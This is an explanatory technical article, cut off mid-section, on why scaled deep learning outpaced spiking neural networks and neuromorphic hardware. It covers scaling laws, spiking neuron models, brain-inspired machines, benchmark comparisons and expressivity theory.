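# Why deep learning scaling outpaced spiking and neuromorphic approaches to AI

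## Spiking networks, neuromorphic chips and scaled deep learning

An artificial neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use deep learning, which relies on networks with many layers. The units in these networks pass numbers to one another, and engineers train the networks on graphics processors (GPUs) with a method called backpropagation. A spiking neural network is closer to biology. Its units keep an internal state over time and communicate by spikes, brief all-or-nothing pulses like those of nerve cells. Neuromorphic chips are modelled on nervous systems, and many are designed to run spiking networks on little power.

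Both lines of work appear in the first issue of *Neural Computation*, from 1989, as Carver Mead (2022) notes in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, a review of the field he founded at the California Institute of Technology. Some papers in that issue used backpropagation to train multilayer networks on general-purpose computers. Others described low-power chips that analysed sensory signals as they arrived. By 2022 the first approach was central to industrial computing, while the second had only recently reached the market. Mead thinks the two are now converging. The reasons the first got much further start with how each kind of network computes.

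### Conventional networks and backpropagation

A unit in a conventional network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function can be a smooth S-shaped curve such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−y) for a sum y, or the simpler rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.3, the sum is 0.7, which a ReLU passes on unchanged. In the simplest networks, a unit keeps no memory of earlier inputs.

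Training a neural network requires working out which way to move each weight. The network processes an example, and a formula called the loss expresses the gap between its output and the right answer as a single number. Backpropagation then works from the output back towards the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next examples. This method relies on derivatives, so a small change in a weight has to produce a small, computable change in the output. A spike breaks that condition because it either happens or doesn't.

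All the units in a layer receive the same inputs, so their weights form a table, or matrix, W, and the layer's sums for an input x are the matrix product Wx. Programmers usually process hundreds of inputs together, which makes x a matrix too. The backward pass also uses matrix products, one to send error signals to the layer below and another to compute the weight changes. GPUs suit this work because they apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and large matrix products keep their arithmetic units busy. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how neural models compute and learn, observes that mainstream chips still favour dense, batched work, and that sparse, asynchronous, local updates typically use them less efficiently.

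### Scaling laws

The cost of training follows from the same arithmetic. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that a language model reads. The two matrix products of the backward pass each cost about as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token, so a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, needs about

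C ≈ 6ND

floating-point operations, or FLOPs. C is the training compute.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the prediction loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as parameters, data or compute grew. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. For compute the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by roughly 11%. This gain was small but predictable, and a laboratory could estimate from small runs what a large one would achieve. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, mattered far less than its size.

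Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the loss, in nats, as

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

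where 1.69 is the part that no amount of scale removes. Their test case was Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, or about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs. The formula gives 1.94 nats for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did indeed beat the larger model across a wide range of tests. Other researchers later recalculated the constants but kept the form.

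A scaling law describes the kind of network it was measured on, here the transformer, the standard design for language models. Other kinds of network have their own curves. A spiking network could fall behind the transformer because it reaches a higher loss for the same compute, or because each useful operation runs too slowly on the available machines for its users to use as much compute.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

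Spiking networks can have the same layout as conventional ones, with the same weighted sums. The difference lies in what happens to the sum. In the standard simple model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the sum flows into a stored quantity called the membrane potential, which leaks away over time. The idea goes back to Louis Lapicque, who in 1907 passed currents through the nerve of a frog's leg and timed the twitch. He concluded that a nerve cell behaves roughly like a circuit with a resistor and a capacitor. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons from Deep Learning*, turn that circuit into a rule for discrete time steps:

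U[t] = βU[t−1] + WX[t] − θS[t−1]

U is the membrane potential, β is the fraction of it carried over to the next step, WX is the weighted input and θ is the threshold. The output S is 1 if U exceeds θ in that step and 0 otherwise. The last term is the reset, which subtracts θ from the potential one step after a spike.

For example, a neuron might have a decay of 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a constant weighted input of 0.3. Its potential starts at zero and reaches 0.3 after the first step. In the second step, the potential decays to 0.27 and the input raises it to 0.57. It reaches 0.813 in the third step and 1.03 in the fourth, so the neuron fires. In the fifth step, the threshold is subtracted after the decay and input, which leaves the potential at 0.23, and it starts to rise again. The reset differs between versions of the model. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (Malcolm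 and Casco-Rodriguez, 2023) gives a formula that applies the reset in the same step as the spike, and some designers set the potential back to zero instead of subtracting the threshold.

Since the output is only ever 0 or 1, a quantity such as the brightness of a pixel has to show up in how often a neuron fires or in when it fires. Running the same neuron for 20 steps with five different inputs illustrates both:

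| Constant input | Spikes in 20 steps | Step of first spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 3 |

The middle column is a rate code, in which the spike count represents the input value. In this example the count tracks the input closely, except for inputs of 0.1 or less, which leak away as fast as they arrive and never push the potential over the threshold. The last column is a timing code, also called a latency code, in which a stronger input produces an earlier spike. A single spike is enough to represent the value, but the time steps in this example are too coarse to distinguish 0.4 from 0.5.

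Greater precision takes more time with either code. A spike count over T steps can take only T + 1 values, so matching the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes 255 steps, whereas a conventional unit passes the number on at once. Researchers disagree about which code is better. Malcolm and Casco-Rodriguez grant that rate codes tolerate errors better and provide more signal for training, but they conclude that timing codes are the best choice for high accuracy at low energy. Eshraghian and colleagues, whom they cite in support, report that in their own experience rate codes reduce accuracy less when ordinary data is converted to spikes.

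A network's firing rate is the share of its neurons that spike in a given time step. A lower rate means less work on hardware that can skip multiplications by 0. Each spike still requires some work, because multiplying a weight by 1 amounts to reading the weight from memory and adding it.

The speed of vision was another reason to study spikes. In *Networks of Spiking Neurons* (1997), Wolfgang Maass, a theorist at the Technical University of Graz, cited experiments in which people analysed and classified a visual pattern in about 100 milliseconds, although the signal has to pass through at least ten stages of neurons. A single visual area of a macaque's brain can finish its part in 20 to 30 milliseconds. The neurons involved usually fire fewer than 100 times a second, so it would take that long just to sample their firing rates. Maass concluded that firing rates were a doubtful basis for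 fast computation in the cortex, and that the timing of single spikes probably carried information.

The same article called spiking networks the "third generation" of neural network models. The first generation consists of threshold units with digital outputs, and the second of units with continuous outputs, such as the sigmoid. Maass was sorting models by their computational unit and making claims about what those units can compute, not about which networks would be easiest to train. He listed support for gradient-based learning, including backpropagation, as a characteristic feature of the second generation. Still, the "third generation" label sounds like a forecast that spiking networks would replace their predecessors, and it probably encouraged that expectation.

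### Neuromorphic hardware

An ordinary computer keeps its memory and processor apart and moves data between them. Neuromorphic chips usually put memory beside the computing units, and they do work only when a signal arrives. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) distinguishes computing near memory from computing in memory. In the first, small blocks of ordinary memory sit next to the circuits that use them. In the second, the memory elements do part of the arithmetic, for instance by using a stored electrical conductance to scale a current. Near-memory designs are closer to commercial use because they rely on standard parts.

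The founding argument for neuromorphic chips was energy efficiency. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Mead compared a microprocessor of the day with the brain. The processor did about 10 million operations a second on one watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. By Mead's rough count, the brain performed 10¹⁶ synaptic operations a second on a few watts, or about 10⁻¹⁶ joules each, which made it a billion times more efficient. Switching a single transistor took only a millionth of the energy of one digital operation. Mead attributed a factor of about 100 of that gap to charging the wires that carried data, and the other factor of 10,000 to using some 10,000 transistors for each operation.

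One remedy was to keep data local, which works on digital chips too. The other was to use the transistor's own physics to compute, since its current depends on voltage in much the same exponential way as the current through a nerve membrane. Mead proposed the name "neuromorphic" for systems built on the organising principles of the nervous system. One example was Misha Mahowald's silicon retina, a chip that compared the light at each point with a weighted average of its surroundings. Its output was a voltage difference, not spikes.

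Mead, the founder of neuromorphic engineering, underestimated how much ordinary chips would improve. In his article, he gave them one more factor of 100 before they reached physical limits, or about 10⁻⁹ joules per operation. Katti and colleagues put modern AI accelerators at around 10⁻¹² joules. The operations are not quite of the same kind, but ordinary chips improved about a thousand times more than Mead had thought possible. The efficiency gap between chips and the brain remains large, and Katti and colleagues estimate that progress is now flattening out.

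Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, describes how digital neuromorphic chips joined Mead's analogue circuits. The digital chips solve the neuron's equations in hardware or software, so they can use the most advanced manufacturing processes and behave the same way every time. But analogue circuits are inherently more energy-efficient, so digital chips omit the part of Mead's original plan that promised the factor of 10,000.

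### Neurons, learning rules and chips

Spiking neurons, brain-like learning rules and neuromorphic hardware can each exist without the others, though people often treat them as a single proposal called "brain-like AI."

A brain-like learning rule changes a connection using only information available at that connection. In Hebbian learning, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity refines this by strengthening the connection if the incoming spike comes shortly before the outgoing one and weakening it if it comes after. Backpropagation, by contrast, has to send error signals back through the entire network. Local rules appeal to chip designers because, as the survey *NeuroTrain* (2026) explains, they avoid carrying errors over long distances and repeatedly coordinating all of a chip's parts, both of which are difficult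 on a chip with distributed memory and little global synchronisation.

Yet the combination is optional, and it is uncommon at scale. Eshraghian and colleagues train spiking neurons with backpropagation on ordinary computers, using a smooth substitute for the spike's missing derivative. Conventional units can also be trained without exact backpropagation, for instance by feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights. Katti and colleagues report that most neuromorphic processors run models trained on GPUs or other classical machines. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) mentions IBM's NorthPole, which uses ideas from the brain to speed up neural networks but is not built around neurons.

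| Combination | Spiking neurons | Brain-like learning | Neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network trained by backpropagation on a GPU | yes | no | no |
| Conventional network trained by feedback alignment on a GPU | no | partly | no |
| GPU-trained spiking network running on a neuromorphic chip | yes | no | yes |
| Mahowald's silicon retina | no | no | yes |
| Spiking network that learns on the chip by spike timing | yes | yes | yes |

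Only the last row is the full programme that many people have in mind. Al Mubasher and Awad find that networks now compute in more ways, including with spikes, but the largest systems of every kind still learn by backpropagation or close relatives of it. So if a network trained by spike timing does badly, the problem may be the learning rule rather than the spiking neuron. Likewise, a chip may save energy because of its memory layout. Kudithipudi and colleagues, who advocate for the field, concede that engineers could reach the same optimisations without imitating the brain, but they expect biology to offer a quicker route.

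### Kinds of evidence

Results and machine sizes since 2012 can show how wide the gap between deep learning and spiking or neuromorphic approaches is, and when it opened. The causes are hard to separate from this record because the winning models also had more money, more data and better software behind them. Theory can be used to work out whether spiking neurons can compute what other units compute, and why they are hard to train, but a proof that a suitable network exists does not provide a way to find its weights.

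Training experiments come closest to isolating the effect of spiking, because a researcher can keep the data and network layout fixed and change only the type of neuron. Their weakness is network size, since a performance penalty found in a small network may shrink or grow in a large one.

Comparing the energy use of spiking and conventional networks requires both calculations and measurements on real chips. Calculations multiply the number of operations by an assumed energy per operation. Their results can reverse if they include the energy used to move data, or if the conventional network stores its numbers in a few bits. Measurements avoid those assumptions, but each applies to only one device and one task, and the result depends heavily on the conventional chip chosen for comparison.

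Another possibility is that deep learning won partly because cheap GPUs happened to suit it. The history of hardware, software and funding can document that head start, but it can't establish what spiking networks would have become with the same investment. Expert arguments about general AI are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, though there is often little else to go on for claims about machines that nobody has built.

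## The record of results and machine sizes since 2012

### From ImageNet to the models of 2026

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a conventional network, later known as AlexNet, that had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. The network's five best guesses missed the right class for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Backpropagation and the network's basic layout dated from the 1980s, and the biggest change since then was the supply of labelled data and computing power.

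Companies then made such networks much larger. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. By late 2026 the strongest models could do a good deal of paid professional work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

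AI models also settled open problems in mathematics that year. In May, as The Decoder reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In December, according to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Spiking research has no results of this kind. The companies keep many details of their models secret, but nothing they have published suggests that these models use spikes.

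### The large brain-inspired machines

The brain-inspired approach was far ahead in neuron counts in 2012. That November, Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced a simulation of 137 trillion synapses and 530 billion neurons, compared with about 86 billion neurons in a human brain. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time on Sequoia, a conventional supercomputer with almost 1.6 million processor cores. The simulation showed that a simulator for IBM's planned neuromorphic chips could reach that size. The chip project led to TrueNorth in 2014. The simulated network wasn't a working model of a human brain. In 2009, the group had announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, and rival neuroscientists had disputed the comparison.

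SpiNNaker, a machine at the University of Manchester, reached its goal of a million processor cores in October 2018. Each core is a small processor of a type common in mobile devices and can simulate about 1,000 neurons, so the full machine could in principle simulate a billion neurons in real time. It draws about 100 kilowatts. Its main use was brain simulation for neuroscientists, and the models were often much smaller than the machine could handle. In 2018, for example, Sacha van Albada and colleagues used it to run a model of about one square millimetre of cortex, with roughly 80,000 neurons.

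SpiNNaker was one of the computing platforms of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who conceived the project, had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow focus and its management, and the project changed its leadership and broadened its aims. It cost about €600 million and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. It left behind brain atlases, a shared research infrastructure called EBRAINS and the neuromorphic machines. SpiNNaker's successor began operating in Dresden in 2025.

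Intel (2024) built Hala Point from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips. The machine is about the size of a microwave oven, supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel compared its neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain, but described the machine as a research prototype. Its first user, Sandia National Laboratories, planned to use it for problems in device physics, computer architecture, computer science and informatics. Intel measured the efficiency figure in its announcement by feeding random noise to a network of 14,784 identical layers. This tests how well the hardware performs calculations, without having it do a useful task.

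The largest Chinese machine, Darwin Monkey or "Wukong", has 960 chips and more than two billion neurons, and typically draws 2,000 watts, according to Zhejiang University's *World’s first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025). insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) puts its synapse count at over 100 billion. Its 2020 predecessor, Darwin Mouse, had just over 100 million neurons. The university compares Darwin Monkey to a macaque's brain, which has roughly six billion neurons, so the machine is closer in size to the macaque's cortex than to its whole brain.

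Darwin Monkey simulates animal brains, from a roundworm's to a macaque's. Zhejiang University says it also runs a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model" that can reason, write and solve mathematical problems, but gives no test scores. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that trains conventional language models on GPUs. Its best-known model, R1, has 671 billion parameters, more than six times Darwin Monkey's stated minimum number of synapses, so the machine presumably runs a smaller DeepSeek model. If so, the machine's most impressive ability probably comes from a conventional network.

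*Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes neuromorphic processors such as Loihi 2 and BrainChip's Akida as largely confined to research prototypes and niche markets.

### Synapses compared with parameters

Neuron counts are a poor guide to ability because most of what a network has learned is stored in its connections. A parameter in a conventional network is usually the weight of a connection, so its closest equivalent in a brain-inspired machine is a synapse.

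| System | Year | Neurons or units | Synapses or parameters | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 650,000 | 60 million | classifying photographs |
| IBM's simulation | 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | testing a simulator |
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | up to 1 billion | varies with the model | simulating brain tissue |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | rarely counted | 70 billion | language tasks |
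| Hala Point | 2024 | up to 1.15 billion | up to 128 billion | computing research |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | brain simulation, a language model |

IBM's simulation had about 800,000 times as many neurons as AlexNet and more than two million times as many connections, but only AlexNet could recognise a photograph. Hala Point has room for nearly twice as many synapses as Chinchilla has parameters. However, training set the value of every Chinchilla parameter, whereas Hala Point's 128 billion synapses are a storage capacity. A synapse can hold a random number, a value copied from anatomy or nothing. Synapses and parameters also differ in other ways. For example, networks for images often use the same weight at many positions, so they have more connections than parameters.

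Spikes may not be the cause of this gap, since deep learning also had far more money, data and staff. Some of that advantage came from the gap, because success on ImageNet drew investors and students to deep learning. A shared benchmark removes part of the imbalance, since any group can download ImageNet's 1.3 million training images and a university laboratory can afford to train a network on them.

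### Spiking networks on ImageNet

For years, much of the research on spiking networks used a far easier test, the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. *Models Developed for Spiking Neural Networks* (Rezghi Shirsavar, Vahabie and Dehaqani, 2022) compared 23 spiking networks on it. The best one trained by backpropagation classified 99.67% of the digits correctly. The best one that learned only by spike timing and reward, without a conventional classifier at the end, classified 97.2% correctly, so it made more than eight times as many errors. Cheng and colleagues likewise conclude that local learning rules worked in shallow networks but were hard to scale to deep ones. The next table is evidence about spiking neurons but not about brain-like learning, because all the spiking networks in it got their weights from backpropagation.

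Researchers have two main ways to build a spiking network for ImageNet. In direct training, they apply backpropagation to the spiking network itself, with a surrogate gradient in place of the spike's missing slope. In conversion, they train a conventional network and then replace its units with spiking neurons. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first guess is right. The first three spiking networks were directly trained and the last is a conversion.

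| Year | Spiking network | Parameters | Time steps | Accuracy | Conventional network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SEW-ResNet | 60 million | 4 | 69.2% | Swin-T (2021) | 29 million | 81.3% |
| 2022 | Spikformer | 66 million | 4 | 74.8% | ConvNeXt-B (2022) | 89 million | 83.8% |
| 2024 | E-SpikeFormer | 173 million | 8 | 86.2% | EVA-02-L (2023) | 305 million | 90.1% |
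| 2026 | EVA-02-L, converted | 305 million | 2, with multi-bit spikes | 89.6% | EVA-02-L before conversion | 305 million | 89.6% |

Most of these figures come from a comparison in *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the EVA-02-L figures and lists two versions of that network with slightly different scores. EVA-02-L was trained on many more images than ImageNet contains, so the third row overstates how much spiking lowers the score.

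Directly trained spiking networks improved quickly. *Spikformer* (2022) adapted the transformer's attention mechanism, which lets each part of an image draw on every other part, to spiking networks. It scored 74.8%, slightly below what the conventional network ResNet-50 had reached in 2015. *QKFormer* (2024) was the first directly trained spiking network to pass 85%. It scored 85.65% with 65 million parameters and four time steps, while Swin Transformer, a conventional network from 2021, scored 84.5% with 88 million parameters. On these figures, the lag behind conventional networks of similar size shrank from about seven years to about three. Much of the progress came from adapting conventional techniques, including residual connections, attention and pretraining networks to fill in hidden parts of an image.

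The comparison by Yao and colleagues shows a similar pattern among models of roughly equal size. Their 83-million-parameter E-SpikeFormer scored 84.0% with eight steps, compared with 83.8% for ConvNeXt-B and 84.0% for CrossFormer-L, which are both slightly larger. But the conventional CAFormer-M36 reached 85.2% with 56 million parameters, while their 52-million-parameter spiking model reached 80.6%. The record of 86.2% was set on images enlarged to 384 by 384 pixels, and the same model scored 85.1% at the standard 224 by 224.

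E-SpikeFormer may also lose accuracy when it runs on real spikes. To save computation, Yao and colleagues trained it with whole numbers that stand for spike counts, and planned to unfold each number into separate spikes when the finished network ran. The two forms give the same result in ordinary layers, which only add up weighted inputs, but they can differ in attention, which multiplies signals together. If two neurons each fire in both of two time steps, multiplying their counts gives 2 × 2 = 4, while multiplying their spikes step by step and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2.

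Xue, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Time-Aligned Spiking Self-Attention*, measured the effect of this flaw by training a version with 5.11 million parameters. It scored 75.41% with whole numbers but only 47.62% with actual spikes. Yao and colleagues report 75.3% for their model of that size, which is close to the whole-number score. After Xue and colleagues changed the training so that only spikes from the same step interacted, the spiking score rose to 74.53%. The flaw can thus be fixed with a loss of about one percentage point, at least in a small model. Xue and colleagues did not test the 173-million-parameter model, so its 86.2% may not hold for a network that runs on spikes. QKFormer predates the whole-number training method, so its 85.65% is the safer record for direct training.

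Published records also depend on careful tuning. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained two spiking transformers on ImageNet with largely the same settings in *STEP*. Spikformer reached 73.69% and a compact QKFormer 73.88%. They attribute QKFormer's low score to using a smaller variant and leaving out optimisations specific to its design. The result suggests that some of QKFormer's lead comes from its training recipe, though it doesn't refute the published figure. More recent work has mainly improved smaller networks. *SAFformer* (2026) scored 80.44% with 27 million parameters, slightly below the 81.3% of the similarly sized Swin-T from 2021.

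Conversion produces higher scores because it starts from a stronger network, but the number of time steps it needs has been a problem. Yao and colleagues list an older conversion method that took 1,024 steps to reach 74.3%. In *Towards High-performance Spiking Transformers from ANN to SNN Conversion* (2025), a converted version of EVA, a network with about a billion parameters, reached 88.6% in four steps, one point below the original. *One-Timestep is Enough* (2025) reports 88.8% for the same network in one step.

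These methods save steps partly by letting each signal carry more information. Gu and colleagues matched EVA-02-L's accuracy in two steps, but each of their "spikes" is a three-bit number from 0 to 7 with a scale attached. Over two steps, a neuron sends 13 bits, compared with 16 for the number it replaces. These signals are closer to a compact number format than to the all-or-nothing pulse of a biological neuron. Gu and colleagues also ran all their experiments on a GPU. A faithful conversion can match the original network but doesn't add abilities to it, so these scores are evidence that spike-like signals can carry what a conventional network has learned, but not that spiking networks can learn it themselves.

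### Event cameras and speech

Photographs don't suit spiking networks particularly well because a still image has no timing. An event camera produces more natural input, since each pixel sends a signal only when the brightness changes and the output already resembles a stream of spikes.

One of the largest collections of such recordings is HAR-DVS, with 107,646 samples of 300 kinds of human action. Yao and colleagues report these results:

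| Network | Type | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | conventional | 33.6 million | 46.5% |
| ACTION-Net | conventional | 27.9 million | 46.9% |
| E-SpikeFormer | spiking | 18.7 million | 49.2% |
| TimeSformer | conventional | 121.2 million | 50.8% |

The spiking network beat two larger conventional ones and came within 1.6 points of a network more than six times its size. That gap is much smaller than in the early ImageNet results. One possible reason is that spikes suit data from event cameras. Another is that these cameras are rare, so researchers have probably put less effort into improving conventional networks on this benchmark than on ImageNet. All three conventional networks were designed for ordinary video.

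The gap is even smaller on DVS-Gesture, a set of 1,342 event-camera recordings of 11 hand and arm gestures. In *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, Oh and Lee (2026) had each network classify the gesture continuously as the events arrived. A conventional network reached 91.1%, the best directly trained spiking network 90.6% and a spiking network made by simple conversion 90.9%. With only four steps per frame, the best directly trained network fell to 88.4%. The test probably has too few classes and recordings to show much difference between networks.

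Oh and Lee also tested harder streams: recorded English speech from the LibriSpeech dataset and video from a moving car. They could not directly train spiking networks with designs as complex as the ones they converted, so their method, LIF-Stream, converts a conventional network. Converted networks typically reset all their neurons before each new frame, but LIF-Stream keeps the neurons' state, so the network only has to compute what has changed. For speech, the table gives the word error rate, or mistakes per 100 words (lower is better). For video, it gives a score out of 100 for detecting objects such as cars and pedestrians (higher is better).

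| Time steps per frame | Speech: word error rate | Video: detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.6% | 12.3 |
| 8 | 19.3% | 21.5 |
| 32 | 12.0% | 26.5 |
| 64 | 9.8% | 27.8 |
| best result at any number of steps | 8.0% | 37.4 |
| conventional original | 7.8% | 37.9 |

The spiking network nearly matches the original on both tasks, but it needs more than 64 steps to do so. Keeping the neurons' state between frames helps most when there are few steps. With eight steps, an otherwise identical network that resets at each frame gets virtually every word wrong.

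The conventional speech network in this comparison is fairly weak. Google's Conformer, a conventional network from 2020, had an error rate of about 2% on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. Its task was easier because it could process a whole recording before transcribing it, whereas Oh and Lee's networks had to transcribe the speech as it arrived.

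## What theory says about spiking neurons and their training

The record since 2012 leaves two possible explanations for why spiking networks lagged. They may be unable to represent what conventional networks can, or training may fail to find the right weights. Mathematicians have largely ruled out the first explanation. The second is better supported, because backpropagation needs slopes and a spike has no usable slope.

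### What spiking networks can represent

Maass's article calling spiking networks the "third generation" also contains a proof that they sometimes need far fewer neurons than sigmoid networks. The proof uses the task of deciding whether any two of n numbers are equal. Each number sets the time of one spike, so equal numbers produce spikes that arrive together. A single receiving neuron can solve the task for any n if its threshold is set so that only spikes arriving together make it fire. A network of sigmoid units needs at least (n − 4)/2 − 1 hidden units, the units between input and output. That is 4,997 hidden units for n = 10,000, a common estimate of the number of synapses on a biological neuron.

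The proof allows either answer when the two closest numbers differ by less than 1 without being equal. It also assumes that two pulses can trigger a neuron, which is unusual in the cortex. Maass therefore analyzed a version that needs six simultaneous pulses, and the minimum fell to 1,663 hidden units. The advantage is real but narrow, because spiking neurons naturally detect coincidences and a layer of 5,000 conventional units is small by today's standards.

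The same article also describes a case where spiking neurons do worse. If each incoming spike adds a flat, step-shaped pulse to the potential, no network of such neurons, however large, can decide whether x₁ + x₂ = x₃, although three simple threshold units can. The limitation disappears once the pulses have a slope, because an incoming spike can then shift the time of the outgoing one by any small amount.

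In *Expressivity of Spiking Neural Networks*, Singh, Fono and Kutyniok (2023) proved that spiking networks can reproduce any ReLU network exactly. In their model, each neuron fires once, and each spike starts a ramp in the receiving neuron's potential. For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 1 and two inputs of weight 1, with no delays. If the inputs fire at times 0 and 0.5, the potential at time t is t + (t − 0.5), which reaches 1 at t = 0.75. Moving the second spike to 0.6 moves the output to 0.8. If the second spike comes after time 1, the first ramp has already triggered the neuron, so the output stays at 1. The output time therefore follows a sloped line and then a flat one, with a bend like the ReLU's. These networks can also produce sudden jumps, which ReLU networks can't.

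The proof assumes idealised neurons. The ramps continue indefinitely, so a spike has a lasting effect, and each neuron's incoming weights must add up to a positive number so that it fires. The limit of one spike per neuron matters less than it seems. In *Equivalence of approximation by networks of single- and multi-spike neurons*, Dold and Petersen (2026) proved that networks with one spike per neuron can approximate functions as well as networks with many, for a large class of models that includes the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a subtractive reset. Switching between the two changes the number of neurons at most in proportion to the maximum number of spikes.

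Most working spiking networks run in discrete time steps, where the comparison is less favourable. *Time to Spike?* (Nguyen, Araya and colleagues, 2025) studies leaky integrate-and-fire networks that receive the same input at every step. With enough neurons, such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, but its output is constant within each region of the input space and jumps at the borders. To approximate y = x between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.01 in a single time step, the paper's construction uses 101 neurons in the first hidden layer, whereas one ReLU unit computes the line exactly.

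More time steps make the staircase finer. Over T steps, a neuron in the first hidden layer could produce 2^T different spike patterns, but Nguyen and colleagues proved that a constant input can produce at most (T² + T + 2)/2 of them. For four steps, that is 11 patterns instead of 16. Later layers can merge the regions of input space that the first layer creates but can't divide them further, whereas in a ReLU network the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

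They tested the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using networks with only 20 neurons in the first hidden layer. Widening the later layers from 20 to 200 neurons raised a conventional network's training accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Spiking networks gained only about 7 points with very few steps, almost 20 with four or eight steps, and about 30 with 16. A spiking network with few steps loses information early, and extra neurons in later layers can't recover it. A wider first layer would also help, so the limitation calls for a larger network or more steps but doesn't make any task impossible.

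Static inputs also don't show what spiking neurons may do best. In *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks*, Hundrieser, Tuchel and colleagues (2025) treated a network as a function from streams of spikes to other streams of spikes. They proved that a spiking network can exactly represent any such function whose output depends only on a limited stretch of the past. For a function of the last m spikes on a single input, the number of neurons needed grows only with the square root of m. With two or more inputs, it can grow exponentially with both m and the number of inputs. Functions built from simple parts avoid this exponential growth, as they do in conventional networks.

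All these theorems concern weights chosen by hand, and none gives a procedure for learning them from examples. Worst-case theory about learning doesn't favour conventional networks either. *Training a Single Sigmoidal Neuron Is Hard* proves that even finding nearly optimal weights for one sigmoid unit is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Backpropagation still works on the problems people care about, as long as it has slopes to follow.

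### Why a spike stops backpropagation

As a function of the membrane potential U, a spiking neuron's output S is a step: 0 up to the threshold θ and 1 above it. Its slope dS/dU is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined. Backpropagation calculates the effect of a weight W on the loss L by multiplying three slopes:

dL/dW = dL/dS × dS/dU × dU/dW

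The middle factor is almost always zero, so the product is zero and the training program does not change the weight. Every error signal passing back through a spiking neuron to an earlier layer also almost always becomes zero, for the same reason.

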